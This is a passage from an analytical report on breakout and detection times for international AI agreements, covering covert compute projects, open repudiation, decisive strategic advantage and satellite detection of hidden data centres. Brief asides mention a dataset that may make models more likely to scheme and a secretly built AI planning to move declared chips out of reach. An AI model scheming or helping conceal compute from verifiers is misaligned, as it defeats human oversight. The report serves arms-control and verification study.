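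Most of these leaks depend on the leader releasing something. A government breaking an agreement in secret would publish no papers and sell no access to its new models, so its rival could not distil them or learn from a product launch that a method worked. Spies might still steal the weights, but they would first have to find the project.

Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. Moonshot AI, one of the three Chinese companies, released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. British and American government testers found it far behind the best American models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. The news site The Decoder suggested that this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced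 hacking requests, so data collected from its public service would contain few useful answers. If that is right, a lead may last longer in the abilities that matter most for security than in general capability.

Unequal compute makes a lead harder to close. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a compute advantage compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. The paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened those controls. Advantages in compute and software multiply, so a leader with eleven times the compute and software 3.2 times as efficient could run about 35 times as much AI work.

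Fewer chips would also slow the follower's progress. Under Forethought's median assumption about parallel work, a research force one-eleventh the size advances about half as fast. At that speed, a six-month lag would grow to about eighteen months by the time the follower had repeated one year of the leader's progress. The shortage of chips for experiments would probably slow the follower further. But repeating a known result is usually easier than finding it, as the quick reply to o1 showed.

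An existing lead also gives the leading country a head start in any covert project that violates an agreement. If the agreement froze both countries where they stand now, a covert Chinese project would need about six months at the previous American pace to reach the level where a covert American project would start.

### How software becomes physical power

A state cannot use better software to overpower another state until that software changes something outside the data centre. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the software feedback loop from two slower ones. In the chip-design loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the chip factories and make the chips.

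| Feedback loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

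Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and the probabilities exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war. The order of the delays is more certain than the figures, because a developer can improve a model's software in weeks by training it further, whereas a chip factory needs a building, specialised machines and many suppliers.

The delays limit what a leader could do while its software gap lasted. In the example above, the ratio stays over 100 for about seven months. At today's speeds, that is long enough to train two new models one after the other, and perhaps to design a better chip, but far too short to build a factory for it.

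AI would also work on shortening the delays. In Forethought's rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and then helps the slower loops start fast. In its bumpier scenario, software stalls after improving about a thousandfold, and growth resumes later through chips and industry. A follower six months behind would probably catch up in software during that pause.

The slower loops also favour different countries. Forethought expects a software explosion to happen first in the United States, which has most of the chips and the leading developers. Progress through chip design would also depend on Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies supply essential parts of the process. Once growth depends on building factories and power stations, China's position improves.

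China employs about 105 million manufacturing workers to America's 13 million and deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, according to *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026). Its electricity demand grew by roughly 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with about 130 in the United States. An American lead in software could therefore shrink or reverse in the industrial stage, unless the United States had already used that lead to make up for its smaller industrial base.

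### What would make the gap irreversible

Arbel and Tokson argue that getting ahead in the AI race does not win it permanently. Weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, so in their view one side could win for good only by permanently disabling the other, through conquest, destruction of its AI industry or a credible threat of annihilation. They accept that self-improving AI might be an exception, but expect a rival to catch up soon after its own systems begin improving themselves, unless the gains are exponential. They doubt the gains will be exponential, because improvements get harder to find and hardware and electricity are limited.

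The arithmetic partly supports this. In the example with a ceiling, the follower catches up within about two years, but for several months the leader's software is more than a hundred times as efficient as the follower's. Whether that advantage is decisive depends on what the leader can do in those months. There are four main proposals for how it might turn a temporary software lead into lasting superiority.

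**Cyber operations** have the shortest delay because the weapon is software. Anthropic expects governments to field new abilities of this kind "in weeks, not years". The best public American models already complete the simulated corporate attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six or seven out of ten attempts. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and actions that would normally set off an alarm had no consequences, so the result is little evidence of how the same models would perform against a military network.

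Cyber damage is also often temporary. In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state could restore disabled command systems, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the government. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A cyberattack, perhaps one that disrupts the rival's AI project, seems more likely to give the leading state time to secure its advantage by other means than to make that advantage irreversible by itself.

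**Undermining nuclear deterrence** would be far more decisive, but Fearon thinks it is very unlikely. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to disable nearly all of a state's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full, so even a brilliant AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could add decoys, move forces at random and disconnect more of its command system from outside networks. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are already disconnected. Missile defence would face manoeuvring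 warheads as well as decoys, and a state that could no longer rely on missiles could deliver bombs by undersea vehicle or smuggle them in.

Fearon's case is strongest against a leader that wants to be sure of success. It is weaker on timing, because several of these countermeasures take time to build. He acknowledges, in discussing conventional missile forces, that time to adjust would help the defender. A state that learned of a rival's breakthrough in submarine detection only after the rival had begun to use it might have months to change its forces. But the leader would also need time to build sensors across large areas of ocean and enough weapons to attack the submarines they detected. And it would risk losing cities if its untried plan failed.

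Even a secure nuclear force would not protect a country from every loss. Fearon allows that a leader in military AI might seize marginal territory, including in disputes between nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons also do not help a country catch up economically or technologically. A country that can still retaliate can resist on matters it considers vital, so by a strict definition its rival lacks a decisive strategic advantage. But the weaker country's government might still regard permanent inferiority in everything else as a defeat that the agreement should have prevented.

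Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. If a government believed its rival was close to being able to disarm it, it might attack first, even if that belief was wrong.

**Weapons research** could produce the sensors or other devices that such an attack would need. In *AI and International Security* (2026), written at OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed, the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate. Navies plan for such submarines to stay hidden for decades, but the designers could not have prepared for that much progress.

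The tenfold speed-up is hypothetical. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI accelerates science and no reliable way to project it. They describe promising work on superconductors that could make submarine detectors more practical, but no confirmed breakthrough. Even with a new detector, engineers would have to turn it into a product, factories would have to make it in quantity, and crews would have to install it and learn to use it. Fearon stresses that each of these steps involves thousands of small decisions by people with different interests, and good ideas alone do not settle those decisions.

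Simple, cheap weapons can avoid some of that delay. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. A software update with better AI could probably improve the drones an army already owns. But neither war involved conquering a nuclear power, and doing that would still require large numbers of drones.

**Industrial growth** is the slowest route and possibly the most durable. If AI-controlled robots can build factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as much, and any improvement in their design accelerates growth. Forethought puts the chance of eventual acceleration at about 90% when all three loops run together. A country that grew this way for long enough could outproduce its rival in everything, including weapons.

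A short lead is worth much less in industrial growth than in software. If industry doubled every year (an illustrative rate, far faster than any modern economy grows), a six-month lead would make the leader's industry only 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as large as its rival's. A rival that started with a larger industrial base could cancel that out. Mass construction would also be hard to hide from satellites. To gain a decisive advantage through industrial growth, the leader would have to stay ahead for years or prevent the other side from building at all.

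### Would slow institutions protect the follower?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If they are right, a large software lead might produce military power only slowly, since much of strategy and command is open-ended.

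Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point in an interview with Pruet and colleagues. He said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and compared an institution that cannot do so to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Businesses have also been slow to absorb AI. Klaassen and McDonald report that only about 40% of firms in the United States and Europe have built it into their workflows, and argue that wide deployment will matter more than having the best model.

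This is good evidence about whole economies, but a decisive move might not require economy-wide adoption. A hacking unit or a weapons laboratory could adopt a new system long before the average company did. Klaassen and McDonald acknowledge that small differences in performance may be decisive in certain military uses. A government that believed it had a few months of superiority would also have a much stronger reason to overcome bureaucratic delays than a company trying to cut costs. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a country would take to bring its computing power under national direction in an emergency. This would help show how well normal adoption rates predict the speed of an emergency effort.

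Slow institutions also hold back the side that has to respond. If both governments take two years to absorb a new technology, the leader still gets it first. The delay protects the follower only if the follower can notice the leader's advantage and respond effectively before the leader can exploit it. A follower that already has countermeasures, such as a dispersed nuclear force, benefits from the leader's delays without having to wait for its own bureaucracy.

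The leader might also hesitate because, during rapid progress, its newest systems would be its least tested, and it would have to rely on them for an operation in which failure could mean nuclear war. Arbel and Tokson consider it extraordinarily reckless to deploy superintelligent systems before anyone can align them reliably. A cautious government might agree, but the calculation behind an agreement cannot rest on the assumption that a government willing to cheat will be cautious.

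### Choosing the endpoint

Breakout time is meaningless until the analyst chooses an endpoint. AI has no agreed endpoint comparable to having enough uranium for one bomb, and the possible endpoints are months or years apart. The delays in this table are illustrative. The figure for the software gap comes from the example above, and the later figures assume that new equipment and production add months or years.

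| Endpoint | Time after AI research is fully automated | What the analyst has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is fully automated | None | The other side could no longer stop or match what follows |
| Software is 100 times as efficient as the rival's | 5 months | Better software is enough to prevent a recovery |
| A disabling weapon is ready for use | 1 year | The rival's existing forces could not survive it |
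| Military superiority in the field | 3 years or more | The rival could still respond effectively until then |

The earliest endpoint requires no prediction about war, and it comes before the leader gains speed, while the other side can still restart its own research without falling far behind. But nothing irreversible has happened by then. If the returns parameter is below 1, progress may slow soon afterwards and the rival may catch up. Full automation is also hard to identify, because people may still do a small but essential share of the work. And as lawful AI research approaches full automation, breakout time measured this way shrinks towards zero before anyone breaks the agreement, which could make every agreement look useless.

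The latest endpoint is closest to what decisive strategic advantage means. It properly accounts for nuclear retaliation, factory construction and the slow adoption of new weapons, and it may allow several years for a response. But the available responses become less effective as the leader advances. Sanctions on chips matter less once the leader has its own supply, and restarting a frozen research programme is little use against a rival whose software is already hundreds of times as efficient. Responses could therefore stop working long before the leader has superior forces in the field.

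That moment is the endpoint for the warning-time condition, and when it falls depends on how the other side plans to respond. If it plans to restart its own AI research, the endpoint should be early, because every month of waiting adds a month to the leader's head start. If it relies on a nuclear force that it has good reason to expect will survive, the endpoint can be much later for threats to its existence, but not for its hope of remaining an equal in AI. An analyst who is unsure should calculate breakout time for both an early and a late endpoint and state the response that each assumes. Otherwise one government could conclude that a breach leaves it five months to respond, while the other concludes that the same breach leaves it three years.

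## Working out how long a breach would take

A state could break an AI agreement by secretly running a project on hidden chips, or by openly repudiating the agreement and using its declared data centres. It could also reach the same capabilities while obeying every written limit, as its algorithms improve and it finds better ways to run the models it already has, though this might not legally be a breach. These routes differ too much in speed to share one breakout time. On reasonable assumptions, a small covert project could take decades and an open repudiation a few weeks.

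### How long one training run takes

The simplest part of the calculation is the length of a single training run. At 40% of its peak speed, as before, an H100 completes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The length of a run in days is therefore

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 3.5 × 10^19).

| H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
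| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 2 million | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 14 days | 145 days |

A hidden cluster of 500,000 chips could pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a day, but it would need 19 months for a training run of 10^28 FLOP. That is about a thousand times as much compute as GPT-4 used, and it is Davidson and Houlden's figure for an AI able to automate research. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company can complete a run of that size in 150 days, which would take about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilization.

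The table assumes that all the chips work together efficiently, which is easiest in one large building. A state hiding a breach would probably prefer several small buildings. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described a Google DeepMind method that cuts the bandwidth needed for training across distant sites by a factor of about a hundred, so spreading out the chips no longer rules out a large run. If spreading them out cut their utilization from 40% to 20%, all the times in the table would double.

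### Why one run is not breakout

Before a final training run, a developer has to do many experiments to work out what to train, and most of them lead nowhere. If a covert project with 500,000 chips used 90% of its compute for experiments, as OpenAI may have done in 2024, it would have 50,000 chips left for final runs, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 19 months instead of 58 days.

The project would then have a model that is probably no better than its rival's existing models. To reach a decisive strategic advantage, it would need several further generations, each building on discoveries from the last. Three runs of 10^27 FLOP, one after another on 50,000 chips, would take nearly five years. Any AIs the project used as researchers would also run on its chips, leaving fewer for everything else.

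A cheater could shorten this by copying published methods instead of running its own experiments, and by starting from a model that its companies had trained lawfully. But copying only takes a project to the level others have already reached. The 58 days in the table are therefore a lower limit on one step of a breach, and a negotiator who used them as the breakout time would badly underestimate how long a breach would take.

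### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most detailed public estimate for a covert project is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, under a proposal called Plan A. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, says in his summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state that trained a dangerous military AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

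The hidden project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development.

These figures are less consistent than the summary suggests, because 1.5% of 200 million is 3 million, six times the size of the project in the scenario. The group's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a commenter under *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that a competent Chinese effort could divert, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The median was 1.5 million when the commenter wrote, without adjusting for the chance that the other side finds the project. The scenario's 500,000 is well below that median.

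The estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion. American intelligence agencies might still have strong suspicions long before they had proof.

The percentages are shares of the world's chips, and China has far fewer chips than the United States. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson puts the shares before the deal at 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. On those shares, China would own 16 million of the 200 million chips, and a hidden stock of 2.8 million would be more than a sixth of its total. The worldwide figure therefore does not support Alexander's statement that the United States could be confident of auditing at least 98.5% of China's chips.

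### How fewer chips slow a project down

The claim that a covert project needs more than a decade depends mainly on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's figure comes from *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, which estimates that a developer with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to go through takeoff, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

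In the model behind this figure, a developer's capability is the sum of all the training it has done, and each FLOP counts for more if the software was better at the time. A developer that loses chips keeps its best AI model, but every later improvement is slower. Software improves in proportion to research effort and gets harder to improve as it advances, with the parameter β measuring how quickly the difficulty rises.

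Suppose that a tenfold cut in chips divides research effort by k and slows overall progress by a factor of N. The smaller project trains at a tenth of the rate but only has to keep up 1/N of the speed, so at any given capability its software must be 10/N times as good as the larger project's. That better software is harder to improve, which slows the project again. Together these give

N = k × (10/N)^β, and so N = (k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).

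If k is 3.6 and β is 1 (illustrative values), N is the square root of 36, which is 6. N approaches 10 if improvements get harder very quickly, and falls towards k if they barely get harder.

A rough reconstruction shows where "more than a decade" could come from. Suppose the leading company would have used 20 million H100-equivalents for research and gone through takeoff in one year (both figures are illustrative). Plan A begins a year before takeoff, which is assumed here to start when AI can take over an AI company's programming. The chip shortage would lengthen that year too, though the model gives a slightly smaller slowdown then than during takeoff, about fivefold for each tenfold cut in chips.

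| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | The year before takeoff lasts | Takeoff lasts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 13 years | 18 years | 31 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6 years | 7.5 years | 14 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 4 years | 4.4 years | 8 years |

On these assumptions, the group's median project does need more than a decade. A project with 1.5% of the world's chips, the share given in Alexander's summary, would need about eight years.

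The table extrapolates the sixfold figure to gaps of up to fortyfold, and other assumptions, such as the 40% guess from the interviews for *AI 2027*, give much smaller slowdowns. Changing only the disputed parameter for parallel work, to Forethought's median, reduces the time that 500,000 chips would need for a one-year takeoff from 18 years to about three. Three years is probably too short, because the estimate accounts for fewer AI researchers but not for fewer experiments or less training.

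In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) calls this parameter central to judging any limit on compute. Most of the uncertainty about it comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. Larsen also writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the scenario, and were still substantially uncertain.

### Leaks, thefts and miscounted chips

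Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so a covert project could read all of it and would not have to discover everything itself. One reply under *Additional research for Plan A* accepts this and uses it to argue for letting the number of chips grow while holding algorithms back, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. This defence works only as long as regulators can hold algorithms back.

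Stealing weights would save even more time. A project that copied the best permitted model would skip the year before takeoff in the table, leaving only the takeoff, which would last 18, 7.5 or 4.4 years depending on how many chips the project had. If takeoff at full compute would have lasted four months instead of a year, those times fall to about 6, 2.5 and 1.5 years. If each copy needed one chip (an illustrative figure), the smallest of the three projects could run 500,000 copies of the stolen model to do research.

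The scenario deals with theft by keeping models in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. Larsen says it is an open question whether the two governments could tell early on if these measures work. In the scenario they quickly become confident that the measures do, and scaling resumes in January 2030. A later date wouldn't harm the plan, but Larsen says the governments must eventually agree on whether anyone can still steal weights.

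A thief could also distil a permitted model through ordinary access to it, and Larsen wants better ways to limit what a project could gain by doing so. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities that Chinese companies extracted from American models. But distillation, like published research, is more useful for catching up with the permitted level than for going beyond it.

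The more extreme worry is that someone finds an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model no longer needs many chips, in which case the number of hidden chips would hardly matter. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan thinks researchers will probably find one, and complains that the plan leaves them free to publish what they discover. Another commenter replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so small projects could not use most of it. Alexander accepts that agreements of this kind become impossible once academic hardware can train a dangerous model, but expects that to take decades.

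Hidden chips also wear out. One commenter's understanding is that most fail after about five years of use, and a covert project could not easily replace them. These failures would probably ruin a project that needed 31 years, but they would hardly affect one that had stolen a good model and needed eighteen months.

The initial count of chips may be wrong. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that chips which Chinese companies smuggle in or use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Inspectors could still count the chips used remotely, because they sit in data centres abroad. But smugglers have good reason to falsify the sales records that a search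 would start from, so which row of the table applies depends on how well investigators can trace smuggled chips.

A covert project would be less dangerous than its speed suggests because it would have far fewer chips than its rival. With 500,000 chips against America's 160 million, it would do less than a third as much AI work as America even if its software were a hundred times as efficient. More copies of a weaker model can't always replace a better one, so a small project could still invent something decisive. But it would probably need a larger software lead than an open project would, or a way to get more chips.

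### Open repudiation

A state that openly repudiates the agreement already has the chips, electricity, staff and models close to the frontier, and it doesn't have to spend time hiding what it does. Its first step is to switch the chips to different work, which requires new instructions but no construction.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI progress by shifting chips away from work that improves models. In their example, such work takes 66% of a company's compute without a limit. With a limit, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. By dropping the limit, the company could more than triple its research compute without buying more chips. If a tenfold change in compute changes the pace of progress sixfold, the company would then progress about two and a half times as fast.

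A government could also combine the chips of several companies, and China has begun building the infrastructure to do this. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, as China's most ambitious effort to centralise computing, pooling it across the country much like an electrical grid. Different companies use different chips and software, so a pooled project would lose some time and efficiency at first.

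The longer an agreement lasts, the faster an open breach could unfold. Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets the number of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Assuming each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, Forethought's Davidson calculates that one would run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

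Algorithms would accumulate as well as chips. Companies would keep researching and publishing new ones, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that left the agreement could start using all the banned methods almost at once. Kokotajlo shares the general concern, and told Rodriguez that a race after a breakdown might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as it would have had without the deal.

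The one-day figure seems too short. It comes from applying a relationship that the AI Futures Project estimated for a tenfold cut to a ten-thousandfold increase. Under Forethought's own assumption about parallel work, a research force ten thousand times as large would make progress only 16 times as fast, so a takeoff that would otherwise last a year would still take about three weeks. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others, however many chips are free. But even three weeks is too short for an agreement whose members need months to respond.

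Davidson's alternative is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. This would make an open breach slower, but better software is what leaks to covert projects. Whether negotiators should limit chips or algorithms more tightly therefore depends on whether they fear an open breach or a covert one more. Davidson leans towards limiting chips first, partly because adding chips later is easier than persuading anyone to destroy them.

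A cheater might also combine the two methods, and this may be the most dangerous case. A state could develop and test better algorithms for years in a small covert project, then repudiate the agreement and run them in its declared data centres. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement describes a version in which a secretly built AI plans how to move a few percent of the declared chips out of the other side's reach. If the long covert stage stayed secret, the other side would get no warning until the short, open stage began.

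### Gains within the limits

Improvements that break no rule have no breakout time in the usual sense, because there is no breach to count from. Negotiators can instead estimate how long a cap on training FLOP will meaningfully limit AI capabilities as algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues give low, central and high figures for efficiency growth of 1.5-fold, threefold and tenfold a year. At those rates, a run at the cap would match a run a hundred times larger at the start after about eleven, four and two years respectively. Companies achieved these gains while also adding staff and chips, so progress under an agreement would probably be slower.

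Much of this progress comes in small pieces. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies regularly find changes equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes find ones equivalent to twice as much, and occasionally find ones equivalent to ten times as much. Five of the small gains, three of the medium ones and one large one multiply to a gain of about 200-fold, yet no regulator would treat any of the small ones as an emergency.

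One critic of Plan A illustrates this with an imaginary Indian company that publishes a paper about a new training dataset, without enough detail for others to fully reconstruct its method. The dataset seems only to make the company's model more pleasant to use, and other companies soon create similar ones. Months later, tests suggest that it may also make models more likely to scheme. By then, the American regulator has to ask a busy president to press other leaders for a ban. The critic doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way. If the critic is right, and efficiency would otherwise have tripled each year, the hundredfold gain would take eight years instead of four.

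A cap on training also leaves developers free to use more compute for inference, which is running a model after it has been trained. They can let the model work on a problem for longer, have many copies try the same problem and keep the best answer, or have thousands of copies work as a team. Each of these makes the same weights more useful. Developers can also train the next model on the best answers, so that it keeps some of the gain from inference. An agreement that counted only training FLOP would miss most of this.

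Neither side necessarily gains on the other, because both can use the same permitted improvements. The danger is that both get closer to fully automating AI research, so a side that later starts a covert project or openly repudiates the agreement has less work left to do.

### How the permitted level changes breakout time

Anyone who breaks an agreement starts from the capability it allows. The earlier example of a software intelligence explosion can show how much this matters. Suppose that it describes progress on the leading company's chips, that the other side stays at the permitted level, and that breakout means having software 100 times as efficient as the other side's. The covert project starts from a copy of the best permitted model and faces the same slowdowns as before.

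| Permitted level when the breach begins | Open breach with the leading company's 20 million chips | Covert project with 1.5 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Four doublings short of full automation | 26 months | 14 years |
| Two doublings short | 16 months | 9 years |
| Full automation | 5 months | 3 years |

If an agreement permitted two years of progress at the old pace of one doubling every six months, breakout time would fall by about four-fifths in both columns, from the top row to the bottom. An agreement that raised its limit every year without changing anything else would therefore leave less and less time to respond to a breach. A reply under *Additional research for Plan A* makes the same point about when to start, saying that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began once AI had taken over programming, and less worrying if it began well over a year before that.

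The United States would move faster than China. If each country put all of its chips into an open breach at full automation, the United States would have 160 million and China 16 million, based on the shares Davidson gives. If pace changes sixfold for each tenfold change in compute, the United States would reach the hundredfold gap in about one month and China in about six. Under Forethought's assumption about parallel work, the United States would take nearly three months and China would still take close to six.

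Plan A would narrow this difference, because it lets China's share of the world's chips rise to 20% by 2040 while the American share falls to 35%. China could then break out almost as quickly as the United States, and both could do it faster than either could at the start.

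## Working out how soon a breach would be seen

Detection time matters for breaches a state tries to keep secret, since a state that openly repudiates an AI agreement alerts the other side itself. On the assumptions used so far, a secret breach could take from eighteen months to three decades. An analyst can work out how good the other side's monitoring would have to be to make an early alert likely, though nobody can predict the month in which the other side would notice the breach.

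### Detection as a monthly rate

The simplest model gives a hidden breach the same chance of coming to light in every month. If h is the detection rate per month, the chance that the other side has noticed by month T is

1 − e^(−hT).

A 90% chance requires hT to be about 2.3. Reaching it within twelve months requires an h of 0.19, or about a 17.5% chance each month. Reaching it within three months requires an h of 0.77, or a 54% chance each month.

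| Chance of detection each month | Time to a 50% chance | Time to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 months | 9.5 years |
| 5% | 14 months | 45 months |
| 10% | 7 months | 22 months |
| 17.5% | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 54% | 27 days | 3 months |

Reaching a 90% chance of detecting a breach always takes 3.3 times as long as reaching a 50% chance. Monitoring with a 50% chance of catching a breach within four months would still miss one breach in ten for a year, so an agreement has to allow for breaches that go undetected that long.

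When AI progresses faster, monitoring needs a higher monthly chance of detecting a breach. In the opening example, the alert had to come by month six, and being 90% sure of that requires a 32% chance of detection each month. When progress ran 1.5 times as fast, the alert had to come by month two, which requires a 68% chance each month for the same certainty.

When channels of detection are independent, their rates add. If satellites detect a breach at a rate of h₁ and informants at a rate of h₂, the chance that both miss it over a time T is e^(−h₁T) × e^(−h₂T) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂)T). Four channels that each have a 5% chance a month of detecting a breach would together have about an 18.5% chance a month. Together they would find 91% of breaches within a year, while each alone would find less than half. More channels also produce more false alarms to check.

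In practice, the channels tend to fail together, because a small project uses little power, needs few chips and employs few people. Suppose, for illustration, that three projects in ten are so well hidden that each of the four channels detects them at a quarter of the usual rate. The chance of detection within a year then falls from 91% to 78%, and reaching 90% takes nearly two years instead of eleven months. A project still undetected after a year would probably be one of the well-hidden ones, so the chance of detecting it would be lower in the second year than in the first.

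### Finding a hidden data centre

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and give off so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that observers can find most facilities as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect.

The main clue is cooling, because a 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers or chiller plants yet fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so that much cooling equipment on a small building looks odd from above. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide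 above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one small open study by Joshua Clymer, who tested an automated classifier for spotting data centres. The classifier found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not rule it out below that. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers.

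A larger facility could go undetected if it were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They describe the uncertainty in this case as large.

A single site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be far too slow for the largest training runs. A state would need five hidden sites of 100,000 or fifty of 10,000 to assemble the 500,000 in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and each extra site would increase the chance of exposure. If each of the fifty had a 1% chance a month of being discovered (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one being discovered would be about 39% a month.

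The limit will become less reassuring as chips improve. Whether satellites can spot a site depends on its power and heat, but the computation a project can get from each watt is rising about 1.6-fold a year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). With chips three years newer, a 10-megawatt site would hold about four times as much computing power. By then, better algorithms would also have reduced the computing power that a breach requires.

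Satellites are more useful for following construction than for finding a finished data centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer announced the project. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

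Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. If an agreement required states to declare new sites, building one in secret would already be a breach, and the other side could notice it before the chips were used for anything prohibited. If twelve months of the project involved visible building work and the chance of detection were 10% a month, the other side would have a 72% chance of noticing before training began.

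A finished site changes little from month to month. An image of its roof doesn't show which chips are inside or what they are doing, though it can give a rough idea of the site's capacity. For Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

Electricity records offer a partly separate check, because data centres draw a high, steady load. But cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them in America, some as large as 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need local utilities to share their records, whereas it can photograph a site from orbit without permission.

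### Following the chips and the people

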